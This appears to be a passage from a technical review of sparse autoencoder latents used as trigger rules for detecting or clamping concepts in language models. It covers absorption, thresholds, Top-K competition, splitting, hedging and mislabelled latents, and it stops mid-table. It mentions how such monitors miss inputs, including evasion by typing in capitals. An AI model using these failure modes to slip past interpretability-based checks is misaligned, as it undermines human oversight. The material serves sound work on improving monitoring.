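Absorption therefore raises the effective threshold from $t$ to $t + \delta$, but only on inputs that contain the child. For a parent of strength 1, the rule misses whenever $\delta \geq 1 - t$. In the toy data with varying strength, a rule with a threshold of 0.05 misses only the input where the parent's strength is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.15, it also misses the input where the strength is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.25, it misses all three inputs that contain the child but still fires easily on the parent alone. These values do not transfer to real dictionaries, where latents have different scales.

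Chanin and colleagues count an input as absorbed only if the parent's latent is completely inactive, and they consider this the better criterion for judging a latent as a classifier. This holds when the classifier's threshold is zero, but with a higher threshold, weak activations below it are also misses.

People usually raise a threshold to reduce spurious triggers, many of which come from weak activations. Suppose that 2,500 inputs contain the parent and 500 of those also contain the child. The parent's strength is spread evenly between 0.75 and 1.25, and $\delta$ is 0.7, so the latent's activation lies between 0.05 and 0.55 on inputs with the child. Another 400 inputs, which do not contain the parent, produce activations spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 has these effects:

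| | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on parent alone | 2,000 of 2,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Fires on parent with child | 500 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Spurious triggers | 400 | 100 |
| Precision | 86% | 96% |
| Recall | 100% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.926 | 0.928 |

Choosing the threshold by F1 would give 0.3. At that threshold, every new miss is on an input with the child, where recall falls to 50 per cent, even though the overall recall of 90 per cent looks acceptable.

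A low threshold recovers the weak activations but, as with full absorption, it does not recover the full effect of the intervention. If the parent's latent has an activation of 0.22, setting it to zero leaves the other 0.78 of the parent's direction in place.

### Thresholds inside the dictionary

Some dictionaries have thresholds of their own. Let $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ be latent $j$'s score, the number that its encoder computes before any cut-off. An ordinary dictionary sets negative scores to zero. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent during training and sets every score up to that threshold to zero:

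$$f_j(x) = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Scores above the threshold pass through at full size, so a trigger rule that uses $f_j$ fires only when $z_j$ exceeds both $t$ and $\theta_j$. If $t$ is already below $\theta_j$, lowering it further doesn't make the rule fire more often. In such a dictionary, a small threshold like the 0.05 in Khoriaty and colleagues' clamping study might never have any effect.

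A learned threshold can make partial absorption look complete. If the parent's latent in the toy data had a threshold of 0.15, its activations on the three inputs with the child would be 0.22, 0 and 0 instead of 0.22, 0.12 and 0.

The usual training objective for JumpReLU dictionaries gives a reason to expect this. It penalises the number of active latents, so a weak correction adds the same penalty as a strong one. Omitting a correction of size $r$ adds $r^2$ to the squared error, so including it lowers the loss only if $r^2$ exceeds the penalty for one more active latent. With a penalty of 0.02, a correction of 0.22 (square 0.048) would lower the loss, but a correction of 0.12 (square 0.014) would not. This is a prediction from the loss, not an experimental result, and Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments did not include JumpReLU dictionaries.

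The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, so the "starts with S" latent that was inactive on "short" may have had a negative score there, or a positive score below its threshold. Its activation would be zero in either case, but reading $z_j$ directly would distinguish them. A trigger rule could also read $z_j$ and apply a lower threshold, but it would then fire on other inputs that the learned threshold had excluded.

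### Competition in Top-K dictionaries

A Top-K dictionary has no fixed cut-off. For each token, it keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets any negative ones among them to zero, and discards the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this relative activation, because whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. In ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, activation is absolute, because it depends only on the latent's own score.

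Their smallest example has three latents, $k = 2$ and an input that is a single number $x$. The scores are $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = x + 2$ and $z_3 = -x + 2$:

| $x$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| $0$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| $2$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

The first latent's score is the same on all three inputs, but the latent is inactive on the middle one because both of the others score higher. Suppose the first latent detects a dangerous pathogen, and the other two detect legal language and tables. A rule based on the first latent would fire on a passage about the pathogen that also contained either strong legal language or a prominent table, but it would miss one that contained a moderate amount of both. Lowering the rule's threshold would not help, because the dictionary has already discarded the score.

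If a ReLU latent is active on two activations, it is also active on their average, because its score there is the average of two positive scores. This doesn't always hold for Top-K latents. The first latent in the example is active at $-2$ and $2$ but not at their average, $0$. Testing a Top-K trigger on two kinds of text therefore doesn't show how it will behave on text that mixes them.

Zhang and colleagues call the loss of positive scores to higher-ranked ones rank interference. Let $C$ be the set of inputs that contain the concept, $P$ the inputs on which the trigger latent's score is positive, and $I$ the part of $P$ on which other latents outrank it. Competition changes the number of errors as follows:

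$$\text{errors with competition} = \text{errors without it} + |C \cap I| - |I \setminus C|$$

Competition between latents stops a latent from firing on inputs where its score is positive but other latents outrank it. This adds a miss for each of those inputs that contains the concept and removes a spurious trigger for each one that doesn't. Suppose that 100 inputs contain the concept, and the score is positive on 90 of them and on 300 other inputs. Without competition, the latent makes 310 errors. If it is outranked on 30 of the 90 and 250 of the 300, it makes only 90 errors. Precision rises from 23 to 55 per cent, but recall falls from 90 to 60 per cent.

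Competition can thus make a latent a better detector overall. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect 15 concepts, made up of ten image classes and five levels of star rating for reviews. They used single latents and combinations in which every latent had to be active. For 12 of the 15 concepts, the best detector from either the ReLU or Top-K dictionaries was a single Top-K latent. They consider this consistent with competition sharpening the latent's boundaries, although the comparison does not isolate that cause.

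Their first-letter tests on Gemma-2-2B show how competition works in a language model. They examined tokens on which a more specific latent was active and the letter's latent was not. In dictionaries with $k = 20$, the letter latent's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. The encoder was therefore still responding to the letter, but the dictionary set the letter latent to zero.

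These misses were wide, however. In dictionaries with $k$ of 80 or more, the letter latent's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, although its score was still among the top 1 to 4 per cent of all latents. A slightly larger $k$ would have recovered almost nothing in these dictionaries, even though the three-latent example makes it look as though removing one rival would let the trigger latent through.

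Reading the score before the selection would recover many of these tokens but would also produce more spurious triggers. In the narrowest dictionaries, with about 4,000 latents, $k = 20$ allows at most 0.5 per cent of latents to be active on a token, whereas a random latent's score is positive at least four times as often.

Much larger values of $k$ do reduce the misses. Zhang and colleagues compared three Top-K dictionaries with about 65,000 latents each:

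| $k$ | Letter's latent active when a more specific one is | Precision of the letter's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 |
| 160 | 91% | 0.42 |
| 640 | 99% | 0.16 |

Each dictionary learned different latents, so looser competition does not explain all of the difference. The trade-off still resembles that of an ordinary threshold, except that $k$ applies to every latent at once, so a rule's designer cannot change it for one trigger.

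All of these tokens appeared in the same short prompt format, after two lines of random examples. The results therefore show that other latents outrank the letter's latent, but not how much the surrounding text affects the ranking. A BatchTopK dictionary selects the highest scores across a whole batch, so a latent could also be active or inactive on the same passage depending on which unrelated texts are in the batch. The usual remedy is to replace the batch selection with a fixed threshold after training, so that whether a latent is active depends only on its own score.

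## How one concept is divided among several features as the dictionary grows

Absorption leaves a latent for the general concept, but that latent fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present. In a wider dictionary, splitting may instead divide the concept among several narrower latents, leaving no general one. A rule based on only one of the narrower latents misses the inputs that belong to the others.

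### From one latent to eleven

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model. In one of their examples, recounted by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a single latent for base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols) split into three in a larger dictionary. The three responded to letters in base64 text, to digits in it, and to base64 that encodes ASCII (plain text characters). Someone planning a rule might have predicted a split between letters and digits, but probably not one based on what the string encodes.

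Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The new latents pointed in directions close to the original's but represented more specific things. But not every new latent comes from a split. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the smallest had no latents close to them.

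### Why wider and sparser dictionaries split concepts

Suppose that a concept comes in two equally common versions, such as a letter in uppercase and in lowercase. The versions share a direction $u$ of length 1, and each adds a direction of its own, $v_1$ or $v_2$, of length $a$. All three directions are at right angles, so the activations are $u + v_1$ and $u + v_2$. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

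| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 1 | $a^2/2$ |
| One latent per version | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A shared latent and one per version | 3 | 2 | 0 |

When a concept has two versions, a single shared latent has to point midway between them, which leaves some error on every input. Giving each version its own latent removes this error and still activates only one latent at a time. The main drawback is that it uses one more latent. In a narrow dictionary, that latent may reduce error more by representing something else, but as the dictionary grows, these better uses run out. Common concepts whose versions differ a lot should therefore split first.

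A designer who wants one trigger for the whole concept would prefer the dictionary with three latents, because its shared latent fires on both versions. Training does not favor this dictionary, because it reconstructs the activations no better than the dictionary with one latent per version and activates twice as many latents. With $a = 0.5$ and decoder vectors of length 1, its penalty on activation strength is 1.5 per input, compared with 1.12 for the other dictionary.

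Templeton and colleagues measured how rare a concept can be and still get its own latent. They looked for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

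Sparsity can also divide a concept in ways unrelated to its subtypes. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that each show one shape (circle, square or triangle) in one colour (red, green or blue). A dictionary with six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, with two latents active per input. With nine latents, it can instead represent each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, although colour and shape are independent and the larger dictionary captures nothing new.

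In the nine-latent dictionary, no latent represents blue alone. If the shapes are equally common, a rule based on the "blue square" latent fires on a third of blue inputs and never on inputs of another colour. This share shrinks quickly as attributes are added. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a dictionary would need 30 latents to represent each value separately or 1,000 to represent every combination, and each blue combination would cover only 1 per cent of blue inputs.

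### Uppercase and lowercase L

Chanin and colleagues found the letter L split between two latents in their first-letter tests on Gemma-2-2B. Both latents aligned with the linear probe for L, and both came from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l", such as the "li" in "Søli", while latent 7657 responds to those that start with an uppercase "L", as in "LIFT".

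They detected such splits with k-sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents together identify a concept. This method first trains a linear probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. It then trains an ordinary probe on only the $k$ latents with the largest weights. If raising $k$ by one substantially improves the F1 score, the added latent probably covers a part of the concept that the others miss.

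For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no added latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues set the cut-off for a split at an F1 gain of 0.03 and report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of what these gains mean. Suppose that two latents have perfect precision and together cover the whole concept, and that the first covers a share $q$. Then F1 rises from $2q/(1+q)$ to 1, a gain of

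$$\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

A gain of 0.08 corresponds to a $q$ of 0.85, so the second latent would cover 15 per cent of the concept. At the cut-off of 0.03, it would cover about 6 per cent. The test therefore finds divisions into a few large parts. If 100 latents each covered 1 per cent of a concept, the second would raise F1 by only about 0.02, so the test would miss the split and the only sign of it would be the low F1 score.

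F1 can also jump because the probe gives the added latent a negative weight, which lets it cancel the first latent's false positives. Checking the sign of the weight distinguishes this case from a split.

Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0. This fits the examples above, because a dictionary that can activate fewer latents per token gains more when one latent replaces two. Shi and colleagues note that a dictionary can score well on the usual quality checks while dividing one of the model's features among several latents.

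### A rule that reads one part of a split

Suppose that latent 7112 fires on every token starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on every token starting with an uppercase "L". A rule meant for the letter, but keyed to latent 7112, has a recall equal to the lowercase share of the L tokens. Its recall thus depends on the text as well as on the latent. The following invented figures assume 1,000 L tokens in each sample and 50 firings on tokens that start with other letters:

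| Lowercase share of L tokens | Correct firings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (running prose) | 850 | 85% | 94% |
| 50% (headings and captions) | 500 | 50% | 91% |
| 5% (a list of surnames) | 50 | 5% | 50% |

The latent, the threshold and the number of false alarms are the same in every row, and only the mix of L tokens changes. Someone who tested the rule only on prose would not find out how it performs on surnames, and a user could evade the rule by typing in capitals.

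For a concept with several parts, and a rule that covers each of them imperfectly, the recall is

$$\text{recall} = \sum_i \pi_i\, r_i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of the concept's inputs that belong to part $i$ and $r_i$ is the rule's recall on that part. The shares $\pi_i$ can change completely between a test set and real use, whereas $r_i$ should be more stable. Reporting the separate values of $r_i$ is therefore more informative than a single figure for recall, provided that the designer knows what the parts are.

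If the rule also clamps latent 7112 to zero, it removes the lowercase version of the concept but not the uppercase version.

### Named boundaries and irregular exceptions

Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a problematic form of splitting. In an ordinary split, the general latent divides along a boundary that a person can name, such as uppercase versus lowercase, so a label can accurately describe what each new latent covers. Absorption instead leaves a general latent whose label appears to cover the whole concept, but the latent has exceptions that no short description captures.

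Zhang and colleagues found that absorbing latents in their first-letter tests mostly responded to particular words or stems, often along with their translations, such as "home", the Spanish "hogar" and the Danish "hjem". Each absorbing latent accounted for about 1 per cent of the tokens that the letter's latent missed, and together they accounted for 50 to 71 per cent.

This is why k-sparse probing separates splitting from absorption. If a letter's latent has perfect precision and 80 per cent recall, adding a latent for a word that makes up 1 per cent of the letter's tokens raises F1 by only about 0.006, well below the cut-off. A designer can repair the L rule after a split by reading one more latent, but would need dozens to catch the tokens missed because of absorption.

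The distinction is clear only when the label is accurate. If someone looks at a few examples of latent 7112, all of them lowercase, and labels it "starts with L", the uppercase tokens become unexplained exceptions. Testing the label on each obvious variant would expose this mistake, but it would not find most absorbed words.

### Moving a rule to another dictionary

A label such as "San Francisco" can cover different inputs in different dictionaries. Suppose a rule uses the San Francisco latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, and someone moves the rule to the largest by choosing the latent with the most similar label. If the eleven San Francisco latents there divided the mentions evenly and without overlap, the new rule would catch 9 per cent of what the old one did.

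Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to compare dictionaries of different sizes. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because it duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already represented. A reconstruction latent can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

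Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers compared decoder vectors instead. In eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they classed a latent as novel if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43 per cent) were novel compared with the smallest, which has 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, so a rule that relies on this latent would have no close match there.

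Other latents did carry over from the smaller dictionary. One pair had a similarity of 0.99 and activated strongly on the same inputs. Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of one latent in the smaller dictionary, as the usual account of splitting predicts. Others resembled several of its latents, which suggests that they represent combinations like "blue square".

Matching decoder vectors is a better way to move a rule to another dictionary than matching labels, but it is not sufficient. Leask and colleagues found that when the decoder similarity of two latents was above 0.5, it predicted how similarly they activated, with an R² of 0.87. Absorption could make this prediction fail badly, because it can stop the parent latent from firing on some inputs while leaving its decoder vector unchanged. A rule could therefore have different recall in two dictionaries whose decoder vectors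 for the concept match perfectly, so the designer has to measure recall again after the move.

### Whether any dictionary has the right units

These difficulties would be temporary if growing dictionaries converged on one correct list of latents. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical. It must be unique and complete, and its latents must be atomic, meaning that they do not break down into simpler parts. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. To test whether a large dictionary's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder vectors instead of the model's activations.

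The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and broke down each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary into about four meta-latents on average. The vector for Albert Einstein combined meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The vector for the Android operating system combined those for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

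To test the descriptions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini those of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The figure may be somewhat too high, because each meta-latent's description drew on all the latents that contained it, including the one being tested. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the decomposition is incomplete.

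The meta-latents nevertheless resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary combine concepts that a smaller dictionary represents separately. For a rule about scientists, this means part of the concept may lie inside latents labelled with people's names. The meta-SAE can identify those latents, but it cannot show whether a general latent for scientists also fires on the same text, because it does not take activations as input.

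Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic units, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. They studied two small models and did not test very large dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had left open whether models are really made up of features or features are just a convenient description.

Trying several widths may still not produce a latent that fits a given concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 dictionaries of different widths and sparsities. In each dictionary, they found the most selective latent for every letter among those that fired on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Only 5 per cent of the selected latents approximately matched their letter, and most of the others were too broad.

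### When a narrow latent is an advantage

Splitting helps a rule that targets only part of a concept, although it harms one that targets the whole concept. Chanin and colleagues note that separate latents for uppercase and lowercase can be more useful than a single latent, depending on the purpose. For example, a rule for capitalised names would work better with latent 7657 than with a latent that covers both cases.

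The benefit of splitting is larger when a rule targets only a small fraction of the concept. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary has a latent for monuments and popular tourist attractions, and their largest has one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose a rule should act only on the bridge, and one in 50 mentions of monuments concerns it. A rule keyed to the monuments latent would have a precision of about 2 per cent even if that latent worked perfectly. A rule keyed to the bridge latent would avoid most of the false triggers.

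A wider dictionary may still lack the narrow latent. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if one flat boundary can. A wider dictionary provides more boundaries, but no single ReLU latent can isolate a concept that others surround on all sides.

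## Why a feature fires on unrelated inputs

Some spurious triggers come from weak activations, and a higher threshold removes them. Others are as strong as the correct firings, so no threshold can separate the two. This happens when the latent detects something broader than its label or when the dictionary has no latent for the intended concept.

### Weak activations

Templeton and colleagues found that a latent's label fit the text less well when the latent activated more weakly. For example, the transit infrastructure latent activated weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

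They offer several possible reasons. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent may respond weakly to related ideas. The dictionary may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or concepts whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

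When a trigger rule clamps a latent to a fixed value, a weak spurious firing causes almost the same intervention as a strong correct one. Clamping to $-300$ moves the activation by 300.1 units along the latent's direction if the latent was at 0.1, and by 310 units if it was at 10. Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations because the strongest ones affect the model most, but that reasoning does not apply to this kind of rule.

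They also observed that rounding weak activations to zero can improve specificity without increasing reconstruction error much. A trigger rule's threshold can improve specificity in the same way, but it makes the rule miss partially absorbed inputs.

### Latents with several meanings

A polysemantic latent fires for two or more unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) lists the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of several concepts. The lists overlapped less for two sparse autoencoders than for the base model, but some latents still appeared on more than one list. Overlap is a rough measure of polysemanticity, since related concepts may share a latent for something they have in common.

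The usual quality checks do not measure polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) points out that they measure reconstruction and sparsity, and that dictionaries optimal on both are routinely polysemantic.

Checks of a latent's label can also miss a second meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing neither, so it would probably not reveal that the label "Socrates" is incomplete.

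Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of dictionaries and found that the latents that contributed most to total activation were less interpretable than the rest. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on each input. An interpretability score averaged over all latents gives these ten very little weight, so a dictionary can score well even if its most active latents are polysemantic.

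*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports more extreme cases in public dictionaries for Meta's open model Llama 3.1. One latent, labelled as references to climate change, is active on almost 97 per cent of tokens. If one token in 100 concerned climate change, a rule that fired whenever this latent was active would have a precision of at most about 1 per cent.

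Some latents activate strongly on the special marker that opens every text. A latent labelled "monetary values and financial information" reaches its maximum activation of 156 there. Even an otherwise reliable latent for coffee activates about as strongly on the marker as on text about coffee. A rule based on that latent would fire at the start of every text unless it skipped the marker.

### Closely related latents

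Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguish between similar latents. They took five latents from layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The list for "references to cafés and coffee culture" included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar", and the list for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew".

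If the labels were accurate, each latent should have responded more strongly to its own list than the other four latents did. With rescaled activations, this was true for only two of the five lists. On the wine and coffee list, the intended latent scored 0.48, while one labelled "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" scored 3.38. The café latent scored highest on its own list but also responded to the other four lists, so a rule intended only for cafés would also fire on other coffee terms.

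The test was small and presented the phrases without context. That probably made the wine and coffee latent do worse, because it responds mainly to words that follow phrases such as "cup of". Ronge and colleagues present their results as examples and do not estimate how common the problem is.

### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents can mix correlated concepts into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error in the training loss.

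Suppose a dictionary has one latent for two concepts, pathogens and laboratories, whose directions $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Texts about pathogens mention laboratories more often than other texts do. A latent that points exactly along $u$ reconstructs pathogens perfectly but misses the laboratories mentioned with them. Tilting it slightly towards $v$ adds a small error when pathogens appear alone but removes a larger one when both concepts appear.

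The best tilt follows from the frequencies. Let the latent's encoder and decoder vectors both be $\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v$, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when pathogens and laboratories, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise. If the decoder has a constant and the sparsity penalty is negligible, a positive tilt gives the lowest squared error when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

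This assumes that $a$ varies more than $b$. If the concepts are independent, their covariance is zero and the latent does not tilt.

The formula agrees with the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues, who trained dictionaries with a single latent on two concepts. The first concept was present in 25 per cent of inputs:

| Second concept present when the first is | Second concept present when the first is not | Predicted amount of $v$ per unit of $u$ | Result of training |
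|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | No mixing |
| 20% | 0% | 0.25 | About a quarter |
| 20% | 10% | 0.23 | Mixing with a weak sparsity penalty, none with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | Negative | Negative mixing |

In the second row, the second concept never occurs alone, so mixing changes how strongly the latent fires but not when. In the third row, mixing causes spurious triggers. With a weak penalty, the formula gives an activation of 0.22 for laboratories alone and 0.98 for pathogens alone. A rule with a threshold of zero would fire on both, with a precision of 77 per cent. A stronger sparsity penalty prevents this mixing by penalising the extra firings. In the last row, the latent fires more weakly when both concepts are present, which can cause missed triggers.

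Any threshold between 0.22 and 0.98 would remove the spurious triggers in this example. But a real latent may contain parts of many concepts. If it contained parts of four other concepts, each at the strength in the third row, and all four appeared without pathogens, its activation would be 91 per cent as strong as for pathogens alone. Only a narrow range of thresholds would then separate the two cases.

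Hedging and absorption differ in cause and in their effects on a rule:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in training | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each concept | Too few for the concepts |
| Relation between concepts | One contains or overlaps the other | Any correlation |
| In a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |
| Encoder and decoder | Change differently | Change in the same way |
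| Typical error | Missed trigger | Spurious trigger, if the other concept can occur alone |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries, then continued training both these dictionaries and unmodified copies. An old latent's decoder vector should lose any part of a concept that now has its own latent, so they measured how far the old vectors had shifted along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. All the dictionaries they tested for Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 latents or fewer showed far more. The experiment measured changes in direction, not how many spurious triggers hedging causes.

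L0 matters as well as width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, report that dictionaries mix correlated concepts when their L0 is too low, and that most commonly used dictionaries have this problem. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing. Reducing absorption does not necessarily help, because nested dictionaries designed to reduce it hedge more.

### No latent for the specific concept

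A dictionary may have a latent for fruit but none for pears. One reason is that pears may be rare in the training data. *HiPACE* (Zhang et al.) gives another: using one shared latent can produce a lower training loss than using separate ones. The paper calls this second case absorption, which is the reverse of the term's usual meaning.

In their model, each child concept consists of the parent's direction $u$, of length 1, plus a direction of its own, of length $\alpha$. All these directions are perpendicular. When $k$ children are present, the activation is

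$$x = k\,u + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

where $r_i$ has length 1 and points in child $i$'s own direction. With a latent for each child, the dictionary reconstructs $x$ exactly but activates $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. With one latent for the parent, it activates only that latent but loses the children's own directions, at a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

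$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

This threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two children and about $1.33\alpha^2$ for four. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the result depends on the number of children:

| Children present | $\lambda_c$ | Cost of separate latents | Cost of a shared latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

The shared latent has an activation of 1 on an apple, a banana or a pear alone, so no threshold can single out pears. If a family has eight equally common members that appear one at a time, a rule that uses the shared latent to detect one of them has a precision of 12.5 per cent. A higher threshold would make the rule worse, because the latent's activation increases with the number of members present. A threshold of 1.5 would exclude a pear on its own but include an apple with a banana.

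The theory compares only two pure strategies, so it does not identify the best possible dictionary. A wide enough dictionary could have a latent for each combination of children, with a loss of only $\lambda$. When just one child is present, separate latents always have a lower loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect siblings that never occur together to share a latent.

The evidence from language models is indirect and comes from one small model, Pythia-160m. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower, but the result was $+0.41$. They attribute this to an effect of family size and disclose that they then developed a different measure, based on the geometry of the decoder vectors. On families they had not used to develop it, the new measure gave correlations of $-0.61$ and $-0.91$ at two layers. This supports a link between the theory and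 the dictionary's structure, but it does not measure how often a shared latent fires on the wrong sibling.

They also argue that hedging does not explain their results, because the latents they checked had closely aligned encoder and decoder vectors (median cosine similarity 0.94). But this alignment does not rule out hedging, because hedging as Chanin and colleagues define it changes both vectors in the same way.

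### Labels that are too narrow

A latent can respond consistently to one pattern and still cause spurious triggers if its label describes only part of that pattern. Ronge and colleagues give several examples from Llama 3.1:

| Label | Also active on |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | exposure in photography |
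| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | "cup of poison" |

The first two latents appear to detect the letters "coff" and "mor" rather than coffee or Morocco. When the researchers suppressed the "coff" latent in a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. A rule that suppresses this latent to prevent talk of coffee could therefore also change the wording of unrelated text, such as an obituary.

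In their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs on which a latent fires as a concept. Whether a latent counts as polysemantic then depends on human vocabulary. "Words containing coff" is a single pattern, but people see coffee and coffins as unrelated. A rule about coffee that uses this latent will fire on coffins however the latent is described. In the same way, a latent chosen to detect dangerous biology can fire on ordinary text about evolution.

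Testing a latent on deliberately varied inputs can reveal the limits of its label. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It did not fire on a typo in English prose, but it did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. If they had stopped at the first example and labelled the latent "misspelled variables", a rule that used it to detect misspellings would also have fired on many other bugs.

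Such tests can never cover the whole region where a ReLU latent is active, because that region lies on one side of a flat boundary and has no outer limit. Zhang and colleagues note that a latent can separate a concept perfectly within a dataset while its region also includes large areas where the dataset has no examples. New kinds of text may fall in those areas and activate the latent.

### Rare concepts and long texts

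If 1 per cent of inputs contain the concept, a rule with a recall of 80 per cent that also fires on 1 per cent of the other inputs has a precision of about 45 per cent. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)\varphi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs with the concept, $r$ is the recall and $\varphi$ is the share of other inputs on which the rule fires. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 50 per cent. To reach 90 per cent at the original recall, the designer would have to reduce $\varphi$ from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. If the concept were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, precision would fall to about 7 per cent.

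If a feature fires wrongly on average once per 1,000 tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong firing is 39 per cent in a 500-token text and about 63 per cent in a 1,000-token text.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Activations often come in runs, as when Templeton and colleagues' code error latent fired almost continuously after a misspelled variable name. Errors can also depend on the topic, since the "coff" latent would fire repeatedly in an article about coffins and perhaps never in one about physics. With the same average of one spurious firing per 1,000 tokens, the share of affected texts could take very different values:

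| Pattern of spurious firings | Texts of 1,000 tokens with at least one |
|---|---|
| Once per text, on the opening marker | 100% |
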